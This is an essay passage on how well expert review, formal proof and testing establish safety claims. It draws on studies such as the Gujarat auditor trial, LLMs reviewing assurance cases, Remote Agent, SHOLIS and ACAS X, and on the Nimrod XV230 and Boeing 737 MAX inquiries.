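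Over 20 test questions, about two true values should then fall outside her ranges. If eight do, her ranges are too narrow and she is overconfident. Anyone could avoid this by giving very wide ranges, so the organisers also score how informative the ranges are. They multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 panels that had used this method since 2006. In 32 of them, weighting the experts by their scores on test questions gave better combined answers than weighting them equally. That comparison favors the method because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the test questions and judged the result on the rest, weighting by score still did better in 26 of the 33 panels.

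Most of the advantage came from narrower ranges. On the questions not used to set the weights, the equally weighted answers were better calibrated. An authority that mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might reasonably prefer them, despite their wider ranges. It also matters that one of the two authors invented the method.

The panels provide good evidence that experts in the same field differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and that a short test can detect some of the difference. They provide much less evidence about whether those experts would notice a flaw in an argument.

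### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The people in these studies had little to gain from a favourable verdict, unlike an assessor who hopes that a company will hire her again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested how much this incentive matters.

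Gujarat required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In a trial of 473 factories, researchers randomly placed about half in a reformed scheme, where they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

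Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Even if all the reported violations were real, 52 of every 59 offending plants received a clean report. A clean report would then raise confidence that a plant was within the limit from 41% to only 44%. Its likelihood ratio would be about 1.13, almost the same as for the invented reviewer who checks only the paperwork.

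Auditors in the reformed scheme were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants in the scheme also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This is strong evidence, because plants were assigned to the scheme at random and the researchers measured pollution independently of the auditors.

The trial tested several changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. That matters for rules that adopt only one of them. California, for instance, forbids payment that depends on the result of an AI assessment but lets the company choose the assessor. An assessor who receives the same fee either way may still expect a reputation for leniency to bring her more clients.

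Emissions from a chimney are also easier to audit than a safety argument. The Gujarat auditors could measure the true emissions, and many evidently reported something else. Better incentives can make reviewers more honest and thorough, but cannot give them knowledge of a hazard that nobody has thought of. Back-checks would also be harder to arrange. An authority could have a second team examine a random sample of safety cases, but if the two teams disagreed, it would have no measurement to settle which was right.

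Kuramitsu (2015), in *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, tried a different incentive by having people review claims whose failure would cause trouble for them personally. The claims concerned an online service in Japan that students used to write and submit programs. No regulator oversaw the service, so its owner, developer and operator, and an instructor who used it, reviewed each other's parts of one assurance case. The case recorded who had made each claim and each objection. This was a single project with no comparison group, but later events showed whether some of the reviewers' judgements were right.

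The operator raised nine objections to the developer's claims. One claim was that students' work would never be lost because the service kept it in a version-control repository. The operator pointed out that a disk could fail and there were no backups. By then it was too late to change the storage, so the operator agreed to deal with the risk while running the service.

When the operator made his claims, the owner and the instructor asked for a help desk but raised no other objections, because they trusted his expertise. He claimed that the servers could expand to meet demand, although he had never tested this with real traffic. The service then failed in the middle of a class. He first suspected software bugs, and it took three weeks to discover that traffic had grown faster than the servers could expand. The team had assumed that 100 students would work from home, with at most five connected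 at once, but about 40 students in a classroom had used it at once.

Kuramitsu concludes that review by competing experts is strong and practical enough to check faulty arguments. The story only partly supports that. The operator had a reason to look for the developer's mistakes and knew enough to find them. The instructor had at least as good a reason to question the server claim, since the failure would disrupt teaching, but apparently did not know enough to doubt it. But the instructor knew how a class uses such a service, and if somebody had asked, the team might have corrected the assumption of five users before the first lesson.

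### Language models as reviewers

Automated reviewers do not need a fee from the company under review, and they can read a case many times. In a November 2025 study, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published assurance cases, including one for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients, and one for the trajectory predictor in Baidu's driverless system. Each model reviewed each case against each of Kelly's four steps. The team used three types of instructions and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

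One member of the team then rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Detailed instructions improved the ratings considerably. GPT-4o averaged 3.59 across the three ratings with a plain request, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.95, the best result in the study, with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. The usefulness ratings were less impressive, with the four models scoring between 3.0 and 3.55 on criticism and defeat, the hardest of Kelly's steps, even with the detailed instructions.

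The models also graded the assurance cases themselves, and they barely agreed with one another. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, depending on the step and the instructions. These values may overstate the disagreement, because the models gave mostly middling grades and kappa tends to be low when raters use only a small part of the scale.

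Nobody could calculate what share of the flaws the models found, because no public collection of assurance cases comes with a list of their flaws. But two of the cases had defects that anyone can verify, including duplicate labels and claims with no support. The models usually found at least half of the duplicate labels but did not reliably find all of them, which an ordinary program could do. They also sometimes overlooked unsupported claims. Gemini correctly flagged one claim about the infusion pump as lacking evidence, but then also flagged a different claim with the same label, for which the developer had provided evidence.

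Some of the models' other complaints were unfair because they concerned documents that the cases cited but that the team did not have and so could not supply. A human assessor who sees only the diagrams would have the same difficulty.

These scores do not reliably show what newer models can do, but the scoring method would be a problem with any model. Raters without an answer key can tell whether a comment is clear, detailed and plausible, but they cannot count the flaws the model missed unless they find them themselves. Yu and colleagues also mention the risk that people will rely too much on automated reviews. That risk is greatest when the reviews read well, which is largely what these ratings measured.

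### The missing experiment

There is therefore very little direct experimental evidence on how well people review safety arguments. Most of it comes from a study in which two reviewers, both authors of the study, read three cases that contained an unknown number of fallacies. Nobody in the studies above gave independent teams of qualified assessors a safety case with known flaws and counted how many they found.

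In a simple experiment, researchers could take ten short safety arguments that experienced assessors had already examined and corrected, then make a second version of each with planted flaws. For the shuttle, the flaws might be a circular argument, test results from an earlier version of the software, a claim broader than its evidence supports, and a missing hazard. Teams with no contact with each other would each receive a random mix of corrected and flawed arguments, without knowing how many were flawed. No team would see both versions of the same argument. Teams would list their objections to each argument, decide whether to pass it, and estimate what share of its flaws they had found.

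The experiment needs the corrected versions because a team that rejected everything would otherwise look perfect. With both versions, the researchers could measure how often a team passes sound and unsound arguments, and from that calculate the likelihood ratio of a pass. They could also measure how often a second team catches flaws that the first one missed.

The number of verdicts would have to be fairly large. If 8 out of 20 flawed arguments pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. If the authority starts at 80% confidence and its assessors pass 90% of sound arguments, a pass could raise its confidence to anything from about 85% to 94%. With 40 passes out of 100, the plausible range for the true rate narrows to 31% to 50%, and the range for confidence after a pass narrows to about 88% to 92%.

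The main obstacle to these experiments is the time that reviews take. The external review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so 100 reviews of that depth would take one person more than 30 years. Short arguments would take far less time to review, but people may read ten pages more carefully than 500, so the detection rates might not apply to full cases. Running a few long reviews alongside the short ones would give some idea of the difference.

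Once the basic experiment existed, researchers could change one thing at a time. They could give half of the teams the list of 33 fallacies or a language model's comments. They could also tell some teams that the developer would choose the assessor for the next, better-paid job. That trial would isolate one of the incentives that the Gujarat scheme combined.

Missing hazards would be the hardest flaws to plant. If researchers delete a hazard they thought of themselves, an assessor may well think of it too, and the experiment will overstate the assessor's ability. For a more demanding test, researchers would choose a system with a long service record, delete a hazard that its operators discovered only through an incident, and use assessors who had not heard about the incident. For a driverless shuttle, they would have few such hazards to choose from until more shuttles had been in service.

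## Review, proof and testing compared on the same systems

A few projects have used more than one method on the same software and recorded what each found. The records show which faults one method found after another had missed them. But the projects were not controlled experiments, since different people applied the methods at different stages, and nobody knows how many faults remained at the end.

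### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technology. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes this as the first operational use of artificial intelligence in space flight. One part of Remote Agent made plans, another diagnosed failures, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans by running many tasks at once. Software like the Executive is hard to test because its behaviour can depend on exactly when the computer switches from one task to another.

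Two years before the flight, Havelund's group had examined part of the Executive with the model checker SPIN. To make the problem small enough, they reduced about 3,000 lines of the program to a 500-line model of how tasks reserve what they need. For example, a task that needs the camera on locks that setting so that no other task can change it. They then checked whether every task releases all its locks before it ends, and whether every task that relies on a locked setting stops if that setting fails unexpectedly. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about one week.

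The group found five errors. Four arose when tasks interrupted each other in unexpected ways, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. The developers thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise. One of the five was in a background process that checked the locks whenever something changed. After each check, the process read a counter to see whether anything else had changed, and if not, it paused until the next signal. If a change arrived between reading the counter and pausing, the process missed the signal. The group suggested blocking interruptions between those two steps.

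About 20 hours after Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft, the engineers could see that it had failed to carry out a command. The Executive had stopped because of a deadlock, in which two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same mistake as in the background process, but in code that the developers had written after the 1997 analysis ended. More than 300 hours of system tests had not triggered the deadlock.

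The mission team found the fault by late Tuesday and completed the rest of the experiment on Friday. The team also wrote a correction but did not send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again.

Havelund and colleagues then tried to find the fault themselves, to see whether their methods could have caught it before the flight. They knew it involved messages between a planning process and an Executive process, but not where it was. Some of them spent about a day reading the code and picked out roughly 700 lines that looked suspicious. They gave these lines to the others without saying what they suspected. The second group built a model of the code, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock.

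The readers cut the program down to a size that the model checker could handle, and the model checker confirmed the suspected fault. Members of both groups had also noticed that the code resembled the 1997 error, so the earlier model checking had made them better reviewers. They also knew that there was a fault to find, an advantage that someone reviewing a safety case doesn't have. Still, a reviewer with a description of the 1997 error and a day to read the code might well have found the second error before launch.

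### SHOLIS

The SHOLIS project recorded 330 faults, compared with the single fault in the Remote Agent case. SHOLIS sounds an alarm on British naval ships when conditions are outside the limits for operating a helicopter. Praxis Critical Systems developed its software in the 1990s under defence standards that required formal methods. The developers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and produced about 150 proofs about it, mostly by hand. They also used software tools to prove that the most critical code matched the specification and that none of the code could cause certain run-time errors, such as division by zero.

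The first three columns below come from *The Value of Verification*, by King, Hammond and colleagues. The last column shows the share of faults divided by the share of effort for the phases whose main purpose was to find faults. The whole project took 19 person-years.

| Phase | Faults found | Effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3.5% | 5% | |
| Proof of the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
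| High-level design | 1.5% | 2% | |
| Detailed design, coding and informal tests | 26.5% | 17.5% | |
| Tests of single units | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Tests of units together | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance tests | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Other, including management | 8% | 32% | |

Proving properties of the specification took by far the least effort per fault found, and unit testing took among the most. Review has no row of its own, but *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, gives some information about it. The developers and a separate checking team from the same company had both formally reviewed the specification before the proofs began. The proof work then found 50 more faults in it. Over the same period and with similar effort, the checking team found four faults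 while working through the specification to write about 300 pages of test cases.

The fault counts can be used to estimate how well the reviews did. The "other" row includes the checking team's work apart from testing, and the "specification" row probably includes the developers' own review. Even if every fault in both rows came from reviewing the specification, the reviews found fewer than 40 faults and missed at least 50. Their detection rate would then be at most about 43%, slightly below the 50% that Basili and Selby's professionals achieved with programs. The true rate was probably lower, because tests of the whole system later found more mistakes in how the specification captured the requirements.

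King and colleagues classify 32 of the faults that the proofs uncovered. Eleven were contradictions, such as two overlapping cases that required different behaviour. Seven were missing cases, such as an instruction to increase a value that had already reached its limit. In another four, the specification did not record what the user had to do before a function became available.

The engineer found the other ten faults while trying to understand each operation well enough to prove anything about it, not through the proof itself. In each case, the operation did the wrong thing or left some value undefined. Very careful reading therefore found nearly a third of the total. A review that required the same care might have found these faults too, for example if each reviewer had to work out and write down what every operation does in every case.

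The proofs also missed faults in two small but critical calculations, which unit tests found, because the proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding. Proof was further limited because the developers had no formal description of some hardware, and because a full statement of what to prove at the top level of the program would have run to thousands of lines. The developers also found a bug in the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. No proof about the source code could have revealed this bug, and they dealt with it by switching off the faulty feature.

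People also had to review the proofs. The two engineers who wrote the proofs about the specification checked each other's work, and the checking team examined a sample and found only typographical errors. The customer did not inspect any of the proofs.

The table probably overstates how efficiently proving the specification finds faults. That was the first phase devoted to finding faults, so the easy ones were still there to find. King and colleagues did not analyse how serious the faults were, and three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which owned the tools for proving the code. The number of faults found per day is also a poor guide to how many remain, which matters more to a helicopter crew. The effort figures may also be out of date, because engineers have become better at using formal techniques since SHOLIS, as Ladkin (2016) notes in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*.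 But records this detailed are unusual. *Please measure verification burden* reports that organisations specialising in proof still rely largely on anecdotes about how much human effort it takes.

### ACAS X

Some systems contain far too much for a person to read. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) analyses ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for large aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing at the time. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or avoid doing one of these. It chooses the advice mainly by using a table of scores that a computer calculated in advance, with entries for 648 billion combinations of circumstances.

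For each piece of advice in the table, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", Jeannin and colleagues worked out where the other aircraft could be for a pilot who followed the advice to always avoid a near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). They proved these conditions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. They then compared the conditions with the table's advice in all 648 billion cases, rather than trying to prove anything about the table directly. The comparison took a cluster of computers about eight days.

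In roughly 15 billion cases, or 2.3%, the table's advice failed the condition even though some other advice would have met it. ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later, and when the researchers allowed for this, between 32 million and 899 million cases remained, depending on how quickly and how hard they assumed the pilot would respond. The higher figure is about 0.14% of the total.

Not all of these cases are dangerous. The researchers proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety, but in some positions an aircraft can fail a condition and still be safe. The designers also had to accept some risk deliberately, because pilots would not tolerate constant interruptions. For each kind of discrepancy, someone who understands flying has to decide whether it is a mistake in the table, an overcautious condition or a reasonable compromise. The analysis produces a list of cases for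 that person to examine, which no reviewer could have compiled by reading.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, which Jeannin and colleagues state openly. The examples in the right-hand column are added here for illustration.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Neither aircraft changes its horizontal speed or direction | One of them turns |
| The other aircraft climbs or descends at a constant rate | Its own pilot reacts to the danger |
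| The pilot follows the advice within a set time and with enough force | The pilot hesitates, or an air traffic controller gives a different instruction |
| Only two aircraft are involved | A third is nearby |
| The system knows exactly where both aircraft are | A sensor gives a wrong position |

In 2002, conflicting instructions from the existing collision-avoidance system and air traffic control contributed to a collision between two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. Reviewers with cockpit experience can say how often pilots hesitate or receive conflicting instructions, which is information the theorem prover cannot provide.

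Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison with the table a thorough test, not a verification. ACAS X calculates values between the table's 648 billion entries, and the researchers checked only the entries. Proof, testing and judgement all contributed to the result, which should be trusted no more than the weakest of them. Later work has looked for more general models. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats the encounter as a game, which can represent the other aircraft's movements as choices.

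### Whether a proof fits the world

A proof shows that a model meets a specification, but the model may not match the real system, and the specification may not say what people want. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months investigating what goes wrong in practice in three research systems with computer-checked proofs. In each system, several servers cooperate to store data so that the service continues if one crashes.

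The researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the proved protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although they specifically looked there. Unproved systems of this type commonly have many protocol bugs, so the proofs were evidently worthwhile.

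Most of the bugs came from mistaken assumptions. One system, Verdi, deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps would lose data. Two of the tool bugs could have made an incorrect program appear verified. The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically amounted to only a few hundred lines, so they would have been a good place for a reviewer with limited time to start.

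One of the specification bugs, in a system called IronFleet, involved duplicate requests. A client may resend a request that seems to have been lost, and many users expect the system to carry it out only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off the check for duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never understood the guarantee to cover duplicates, and they added a comment to the code to make that clear. No proof could have settled who was right, because the two groups disagreed about what the system should guarantee.

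Gaps between a specification and the code also appear when engineers prove only the design. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. The company argues that a formal specification prevents many bugs but that the final code is only as good as the assumptions of the people or language models that write it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a reason to stress the limits of proof, but the results from Verdi support its point.

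Computer scientists were arguing about these limits long before anyone could prove systems of this size. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis claimed that mathematicians come to trust a theorem largely through a kind of peer review, in which other people read its proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use it in their own work. They thought nobody would do this for the long and tedious proof of a program.

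Fetzer was also sceptical, but for a different reason. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he distinguished an algorithm, an abstract object that people can prove things about, from a program running on a physical machine. The machine's behaviour depends on physical causes, so people can learn about it only from experience. A proof about the algorithm therefore cannot prove what the machine will do, however many mathematicians review it.

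Tools that check every step have since weakened the first objection. People no longer have to read thousands of routine steps to trust them, but they still need to read the specification and the assumptions. Fetzer's objection has held up better. One of Verdi's bugs was in code that a tool had generated from the proved program. When a server that had been down fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the code ran out of memory and another server crashed. The proof did not account for the machine's limited memory.

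Despite Fetzer's distinction, proof is useful for real machines because it can rule out a whole class of mistakes and leave fewer things to check by other means. But anyone who relies on a proof has to argue that it covers what matters. Galloway and Paige, in *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards*, offer a template for arguing that a particular kind of proof can safely replace a particular kind of test. A reviewer can then examine that argument like any other part of a safety case.

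### How much testing is enough

Tests of a finished system involve the real machine, so they avoid Fetzer's objection. Their main weakness is that rare failures take a very long time to appear. Suppose that the driverless shuttle fails on a proportion p of its trips. The probability that it completes n trips without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, the company must complete enough trips to bring this probability down to 5%:

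n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A company therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free trips to show that the shuttle fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000. The same rule gives much larger numbers for the failure rates that matter most in safety.

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure in 1,000 trips | 3,000 trips |
| Fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (SIL 1) | 300,000 hours, or about 34 years |
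| Fewer deaths per mile than on US roads | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The road-death figure comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died during that driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. AdaCore, which sells programming tools for critical software, gives one failure in a billion hours as roughly the strictest target for the most critical systems.

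These totals also depend on the tests resembling real use and the system staying the same throughout. If the shuttle company updates its driving software after 100 million miles, it must justify counting those miles towards the new version. It also needs someone to judge whether the test routes had enough rain, darkness and obstructions such as badly parked ambulances. More common events are much easier to measure, so operators of driverless fleets can collect useful figures on minor crashes long before they can draw firm conclusions about deaths.

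Remote Agent shows how little a long run of successful tests can rule out. By the same rule, 300 hours without a deadlock would be consistent with one deadlock every 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of the flight would have been about 18%. This calculation assumes the tests perfectly imitated the flight, which they did not, because nobody had anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred.

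### Learned components

Engineers can prove less about components trained on examples, such as the network that recognises pedestrians in the shuttle's camera pictures. They can prove some properties of some networks, for example that no change below a certain size to one particular picture will alter the network's answer. Such a proof does not guarantee that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a different coat, or show that its original answer was correct.

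Part of the obstacle is the number of possible inputs. Jeannin and colleagues could check every entry in the ACAS X table because there were only 648 billion. A tiny greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has more than 10<sup>24,000</sup> possible versions. Even faster computers could not check them one by one, so proofs about networks have to cover large groups of images at once.

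Specification is a harder problem. A near collision between aircraft can be defined in feet, but as of 2026 nobody has a mathematical definition that separates pictures with a pedestrian from pictures without one. Without that definition, engineers cannot even state the theorem that the network always recognises pedestrians. Specification is harder still for a general-purpose language model. Its developers may want to show that it never gives dangerous help, but whether an answer is dangerous can depend on who asks and what they already know.

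One way around this is to prove something about a simpler program that can overrule the network, rather than about the network itself. The shuttle might have a separate emergency program that brakes whenever a distance sensor detects an object too close for a comfortable stop. Engineers could prove that this program always commands the brakes in time if the sensor reports every object and the brakes work as described. Testing and inspection would have to support those two conditions. The proof would also not cover the risk that the shuttle brakes so often that other vehicles hit it from behind.

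### Which claims each method can settle

Certification rules treat proof, tests and review differently, and the projects above suggest where each is useful. The table applies the three methods to claims about the shuttle.

| Claim | Proof | Testing | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door software never opens the doors while the wheels turn | Can settle this for a model | Can find a failure, but not rule one out | Can check that the model matches the doors |
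| No two tasks in the control software can deadlock | Can settle this for a model | May miss rare timings | Can pick out suspicious code |
| The shuttle stops for at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians | No usable definition of a pedestrian | Can settle this with 95% confidence after about 3,000 realistic trials without a miss | Can judge whether the trials are realistic |
| The shuttle causes fewer deaths per mile than human drivers | Cannot settle this | Needs hundreds of millions of miles | Can offer only a weak opinion |
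| The test report concerns the current software | Not needed | Not needed | Can settle this from the records |
| The specification says what passengers need | Can expose contradictions and missing cases | Can show unwanted behaviour | Can find mistakes, but not rule them out |
| The list of hazards is complete | Cannot settle this | Can reveal a missing hazard | Can find a missing hazard, but not rule one out |
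| The remaining risk is acceptable | Cannot settle this | Can supply figures | Can inform the decision |

Some engineers regard review as a weaker version of the evidence that proof and testing provide, to use when nothing better is available. That is broadly right for the first two claims in the table. If a model checker has explored every state of an accurate model and found no deadlock, an expert who has read the same code and noticed none adds very little. SHOLIS also supports this view, since the proofs exposed another 50 faults after two teams had reviewed the specification.

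The view is less convincing when a proof depends on an assumption. Suppose the emergency-brake proof is correct but the authority is only 80% confident that its assumptions hold. The proof justifies no more than 80% confidence that the brake will always operate in time, and checking the proof again will not raise that figure. If the assessor from the earlier examples judges the assumptions as accurately as arguments, a pass from her raises it to 90%.

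Testing can also raise the probability that the assumption is correct, so it can be compared directly with review. If a wrong assumption would make the brake fail on one trip in 1,000, then 1,000 trips without a failure have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, slightly better than the assessor's 2.25. If it would cause a failure on only one trip in a million, the same 1,000 trips have a likelihood ratio of about 1.001 and provide almost no evidence. The assessor's pass would still have a ratio of 2.25, provided that the mistake is just as easy to see on paper.

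A test reveals a fault only if something triggers it, whereas a reviewer can notice a fault that has never caused trouble. People who had spent a day with the Remote Agent code could therefore pick out an error that 300 hours of tests had not triggered. Review and testing miss different faults, so review is not simply a weaker form of testing. This advantage is smaller for a new technology, because reviewers may not know its rare hazards either.

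## Accident inquiries in which review failed

Investigators of a serious accident can often demand the documents that reviewers had and question the reviewers about what they did with them, which researchers seldom can. Readers can therefore learn a great deal from inquiry reports about how a review that looked adequate on paper went wrong, but very little about how often that happens.

### An adviser who did not read the reports

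On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The British defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the wider causes. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and met a very hot air duct in the lower fuselage. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

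Regulations introduced in September 2002 made a safety case compulsory for military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the other two organisations the impression that it had finished the task properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.

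An independent adviser should be able to catch this kind of omission, but QinetiQ agreed to BAE's work without reading any of the reports on it. QinetiQ had sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and never clarified its own role. An assessment plan like the one the ISA Working Group later recommended would at least have required someone to list the documents the adviser would read.

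QinetiQ's agreement provided almost no evidence, because a person who has not read a report is about as likely to approve a bad one as a good one. Nobody could have seen this problem from the organisation chart, because QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE, and certification rules usually require no more organisational separation than that, even at their strictest levels.

The ministry's project team did little better. It put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and failed to appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case properly, contrary to its own safety plan. In the third phase it dealt with the hazards BAE had left open and rated H73 "tolerable".

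Haddon-Cave traces much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the arithmetic used for testing in the previous section, 30 years without such a fire would show with 95% confidence only that the fleet's average rate was below about one fire every ten years. Some of those years also came before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, and many came before the heavy flying over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

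The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have challenged the assumption, but they took no part in the safety case. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, reports that very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the case existed. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, while the case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thinks should have been a "wake up call".

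The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports BAE's response that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined". The physical evidence was incomplete because enemy forces near the crash site cut the first examination short and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The RAF's investigators had to rely on photographs and recording equipment, but British and American accident specialists confirmed their main conclusions. The finding that QinetiQ had not read the reports does not depend on what started the fire.

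Haddon-Cave's claim that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss is harder to establish. Before September 2006, somebody would have had to recognise H73 as catastrophic and persuade the ministry to repair or ground the aircraft. The project team considered H73 and misjudged it, and a QinetiQ engineer who had read the reports might have made the same mistake. But the danger was not subtle, since the bay had fuel close to a very hot duct and no fire-suppression system. A reviewer could have asked about that without predicting the accident.

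### A regulator that did not know what had changed

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. It has an automatic flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which can push the nose down without pilot input. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected that in both cases a single faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall, and that MCAS had then forced the nose down.

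The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The findings are in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The team had 29 members, including specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and none of its FAA members had worked on the certification of the MAX. They worked from about May to September 2019 and spent two weeks reviewing Boeing's certification documents.

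The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals for the MAX to Boeing employees, as American law allows. Most aviation authorities delegate approvals, partly because manufacturers employ many of the people who understand the technology. The review team thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review team found that FAA staff knew too little about MCAS, and were too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The team also concluded that a shortage of resources may have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and that some FAA engineers had limited experience of key technical areas. It heard of signs that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had come under undue pressure.

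MCAS changed during certification, which was part of the problem. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed, then adapted it to reduce the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at low speed. This made a relatively benign system much more aggressive. Boeing did not consistently update the certification documents, including the safety assessments, and nobody adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the design or identified how the changes might add to the pilots' workload.

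The documents were so extensive and fragmented that even a diligent reader would have struggled with them, and none of those submitted to the FAA evaluated MCAS as one complete function. Information on MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board responsible for assessing pilot training needs was not fully aware of the function and could not assess the training properly.

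The rules for modified aircraft narrowed the review further. An applicant has to reassess only what it changes and what the change affects. MCAS was new, but the sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air were the same as on the previous 737. MCAS did not affect these sensors, so the rules did not require reassessing them, even though a bad reading from one could set off MCAS. The team recommended that reviews also cover the parts that affect a change. A review of the driverless shuttle could have a similar gap if the company rewrote the braking software but kept the old distance sensor, and the assessor looked only at what the new software might affect.

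Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules then in force for deciding which requirements the MAX had to meet. The team's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote in his covering letter that when systems interact in ways regulators have not foreseen, a design that complies with every regulation may not be safe. Some of the Boeing engineers the team met described a process focused on meeting individual requirements, and they did not always understand the safety reasons for those requirements.

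Boeing had also assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would act immediately to reduce heavy forces on the controls. The crews of the two aircraft did not respond as assumed. No one had designed a test of how people would cope with MCAS, because no one had identified it as needing such extra attention. When the FAA (2021) re-examined the aircraft, it listed the dependence on a single sensor as the first safety issue, followed by MCAS's ability to reset itself and repeat its commands.

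European and Canadian authorities had also reviewed how Boeing guarded against design errors, so on paper the MAX had several independent reviewers. But if they all worked from documents that understated what MCAS could do, they would probably all have missed the same thing.

### Experts with no power to stop a dive

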